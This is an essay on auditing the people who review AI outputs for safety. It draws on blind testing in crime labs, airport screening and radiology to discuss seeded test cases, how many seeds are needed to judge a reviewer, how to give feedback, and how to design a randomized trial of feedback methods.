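The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, has a lot of experience with blind testing. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how its quality staff, who are independent of the casework sections, submit fake evidence under the names of cooperating police officers. The laboratory wants fakes to make up 5% of the caseload. Analysts have spotted some of them. One fingerprint specialist said of a planted tool, "[N]o one holds a crowbar like this." Several blood samples with nearly consecutive case numbers arrived in the same rack.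 The handwriting on the forms was neater than most police officers', so the staff began writing with their other hand.

Analysts tell the laboratory about these clues because its director gives a $10 coffee card to anyone who correctly reports a fake. A wrong guess costs the analyst a dollar. Toxicology analysts identified fewer than 5% of the first 317 fakes. A company could easily offer the same bet to the people who judge its AI outputs. The clues that an output is fake might be an older model's style, a conversation with no history or a date out of sequence.

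Reviewers may also come to recognize the seeds. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but average scores still rose to around 90% by the later part of the study. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become better at finding weapons or more familiar with the images. They advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%.

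Seeds for reviewers of AI outputs would need replacing much faster, because the models change. People outside the review team could write new ones from current models' outputs. A company could also compare the team's scores on the seeds with its results on the random sample. If reviewers catch more seeds but no more of the real unsafe outputs, they are probably learning to recognize the seeds. Even varied seeds can only test for kinds of mistake that people already know about.

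A perfect score on seeded cases can also understate the error rate. The Houston laboratory had completed 25 fake firearms cases by the end of 2018 and got all of them right, but even with an error rate of 11%, it would have done so about one time in 20. The fakes may also have been easier than real cases. If most reviewers miss the same seed, the auditor should recheck the seed's expected answer before telling any of them they were wrong.

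### How many seeds before judging a person?

Fifty seeds are too few to rank 20 reviewers. Psychologists measure a test's reliability as the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.7 took between 93 and 189 seeded images per airport officer, depending on the half-year. The number rose as scores bunched together near the top. The usual advice is to require at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 images per officer, which is 32 to 65 weeks at five seeds a week. The numbers would be different for people reviewing AI outputs, particularly if they vary more in skill than airport officers do.

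*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling results over time and using a large library that represents the items officers have to find. A reviewer who does badly on 50 seeds about one topic may still judge other topics well.

A very weak reviewer can be detected sooner. Suppose the company flags anyone who catches 28 or fewer of 50 seeds for a closer look. A reviewer who truly catches half of unsafe outputs would be flagged about 84% of the time, while one who catches 80% would be flagged about once in 10,000 tries. Ten weeks of seeding is therefore enough for a first warning, provided the seeds are about as hard as real cases.

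### What to tell reviewers, and when

The Cochrane review *Audit and feedback* found that professionals followed recommended practice 6.2 percentage points more often on average when they received feedback from an audit. The median gain was only 2.7 points, so some large gains pulled up the average. Gains tended to be larger when people received a specific plan for improvement, their individual figures, or a comparison with top performers. Surprisingly, they tended to be smaller when feedback was repeated. These findings come mostly from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain them.

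About half of those trials dealt with prescribing, which a doctor can improve by deciding to. To help reviewers recognise unsafe outputs, feedback probably needs to include the output, the passage that made it unsafe, the relevant rule and a short explanation. Ho and Yin's crowd workers improved only when an expert explained the answer and the next questions used the same idea, so reviewers should get several similar cases after the feedback. Some should be harmless, or reviewers may learn to flag everything of that type. For the same reason, personal statistics should show misses and false alarms together.

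There is little direct evidence on how soon feedback should come. Milička's volunteers improved when they saw the answer after every pair of texts, but the experiment did not compare a day's delay with a month's. It seems reasonable to explain a mistake within a few days, while the reviewer still remembers the case, but auditors should wait until the arbitrator has decided.

Reviewers who flag a seed could be told immediately that it was one, just as airport officers who press the button learn immediately whether the software had planted the item. But reviewers may warn one another about a seed, so the company would have to retire it quickly. Buser and colleagues also mention that officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted item. A reviewer who flags an output and reads "this was not a test" could make the same mistake.

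### Teaching people and removing them

A company puts its users at risk if it lets a reviewer keep missing half of the unsafe outputs to keep meetings friendly. Donnelly and colleagues want to drop numerical scores from peer learning, but they accept that a separate process is needed to protect patients from doctors who are ill, misuse drugs or have lost their knowledge. Clients and regulators may also reasonably want evidence about individual reviewers.

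Radiology has examples of both kinds of accountability. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) describes an outside panel that reviewed 200 to 300 random cases for each of 42 radiologists and found significant errors in 3.5% of cases. An outside panel has less reason to be polite, although a sample of this size measures each radiologist only roughly. The Californian practice that Haas and colleagues describe kept its old audit of a random 2% of cases when it started its ungraded lunchtime meetings. In the audit, a committee graded anonymised reports, and the worst went to the head of radiology, who could draw up an improvement plan.

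The evidence that discipline interferes with learning is weaker than proponents of this view suggest. Donnelly and colleagues recall meetings in which people argued about the score instead of discussing the error, but they offer no data on accuracy. Airports routinely combine discipline with learning. European rules require extra training for officers who score too low on seeded items, and some airports reward or penalise people according to their scores. Detection of seeded items still rose at the airport in Buser's study, though the cause is unclear.

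Part of the difference may be that airport officers are scored against an answer key, while radiologists are scored by colleagues who have to work with them afterwards. That suggests using seeded cases for accountability and colleagues' submissions only for teaching. Reviewers should know the rules in advance, including the minimum score and what happens if they miss it. Anyone who falls short could get a second batch of new seeded cases, then retraining, before the company takes them off the work. The Houston laboratory similarly told its analysts that it would handle errors on fakes like any other quality problem.

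### What organisations have published

Meta's practice, as described by Luo and Gao, is the closest to this design. The main difference is that Meta also uses test scores to reassign work, which may raise quality but makes learning impossible to measure. They also report that Meta's AI judges had been in use for more than a year and each part looked acceptable, but the first full audit found that their combined verdict on whether the agent was at fault was no better than chance. Auditors should therefore check the final verdict as well as the steps that lead to it.

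Other recent projects use parts of the design:

- *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) compared seven reviewers with a reference standard in two rounds, with feedback between them. Average agreement rose from 73.6% to 77.4%. The project then excluded the one reviewer whose agreement fell. There was no control group, so easier cases or practice could explain the gain.
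- *PrivacyAlign* uses an AI judge to find annotators who write vague explanations. A person checks those with many flags, and the project removes confirmed poor annotators along with all their work. This may catch careless people, but someone can defend a wrong verdict with a very specific explanation.
- *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a project on image generators, admits only crowd workers who score at least 85% on an exam, gives them a known-answer image about one time in ten and blocks those who get such images wrong. If one mistake was enough, a worker who was right 95% of the time would have about a one in three chance of getting through a full day of 200 tasks. A blocked worker also has no chance to do better next time.

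These projects check people more strictly than Anthropic did in 2022. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that they didn't filter crowd workers by agreement, apart from banning a few whose data were very poor. They wanted workers to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so an auditor would have had no rule by which to judge a verdict wrong.

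Content moderation has a form of outside audit that AI review mostly lacks. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre's experts decide whether a platform followed its own policies, though their decisions don't bind the platform. If the centre doesn't receive the content within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. An auditor should count these default decisions separately, because nobody has judged the content.

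The centre also hears complaints about posts that platforms left up, so it can find misses as well as false alarms. Courthouse News reports that the centre reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to remove alleged hate speech and overturned 70% of them. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that European users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. People choose which decisions to contest, so these are targeted samples. They are useful for finding bad rules and bad decisions, but neither figure is an error rate for moderators.

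Platforms' own figures can be just as incomplete. Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions against violating content. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful posts the software missed or how accurate human moderators are.

### A trial that could separate learning from recording

To find out whether feedback makes reviewers better, an organisation could audit everyone in the same way and vary only what they hear about it. It would randomly assign reviewers to one of three groups for six months:

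- The first group gets no feedback until the trial is over. Auditors only record its results.
- The second group gets monthly statistics on misses and false alarms, with the top reviewers' figures for comparison.
- The third group sees each confirmed mistake within days, with the rule and an explanation, and then judges several similar outputs.

All three groups would have the same number of seeds, because seeding can change how people work. They would also have the same paid time away from the queue, which the first two groups could spend rereading the rules. Auditors would correct dangerous verdicts in every group during the trial, so users would not have to wait until it ended for those corrections.

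Staffing and rules have to stay fixed. Nobody's share of the work could depend on their scores, and any unavoidable rule change would apply to everyone on the same day. The researchers would count people in their original groups even if they left, and ask leavers to take the final test. Anyone who did so badly that they had to stop live work would also stay in the analysis.

Everyone would take one test at the start and a different one at the end, using unseen cases, some from models released during the trial. Auditors would also re-review a random sample of live work without knowing which group each reviewer belonged to. Tracking both misses and false alarms would show whether feedback had improved people's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones or only made them more cautious. Another test three months after the feedback stops would show whether any gain lasts.

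Telling a 3% error rate from a 6% one takes about 750 verdicts per group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That assumes independent verdicts, but one reviewer's verdicts resemble each other because some people are more accurate than others. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of verdicts per reviewer and ρ is the share of the variation in verdicts' correctness that comes from differences between reviewers. If reviewers' true error rates have a standard deviation of about three points, ρ is roughly 0.02. With 100 verdicts each, the requirement triples to about 2,230 verdicts, or 23 reviewers in each group.

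Collecting more verdicts per reviewer can't fully compensate for having fewer reviewers. When ρ is 0.02, one reviewer always provides less information than 50 independent verdicts would, however many cases they judge. If the team of 20 in the earlier example were split into three groups of six or seven, no group could match 750 independent verdicts.

The overall error rate is also a poor main outcome when unsafe outputs are rare, so the trial should be large enough to detect a change in sensitivity. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290 unsafe cases per group before the correction. If reviewers' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of about ten points, a final test with 50 unsafe cases would need 21 reviewers in each group. Three groups of 25, or 75 reviewers in all, would allow for a few people who never take the test. Carney's trial of personal statistics had 31 radiologists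 in its main comparison.

Getting an answer from live work takes longer because unsafe cases arrive slowly. With 25 reviewers in each group and a random audit of 5%, the researchers would need about a year to detect the same rise in sensitivity. Doubling the audit to 10% would cut that to about six months.
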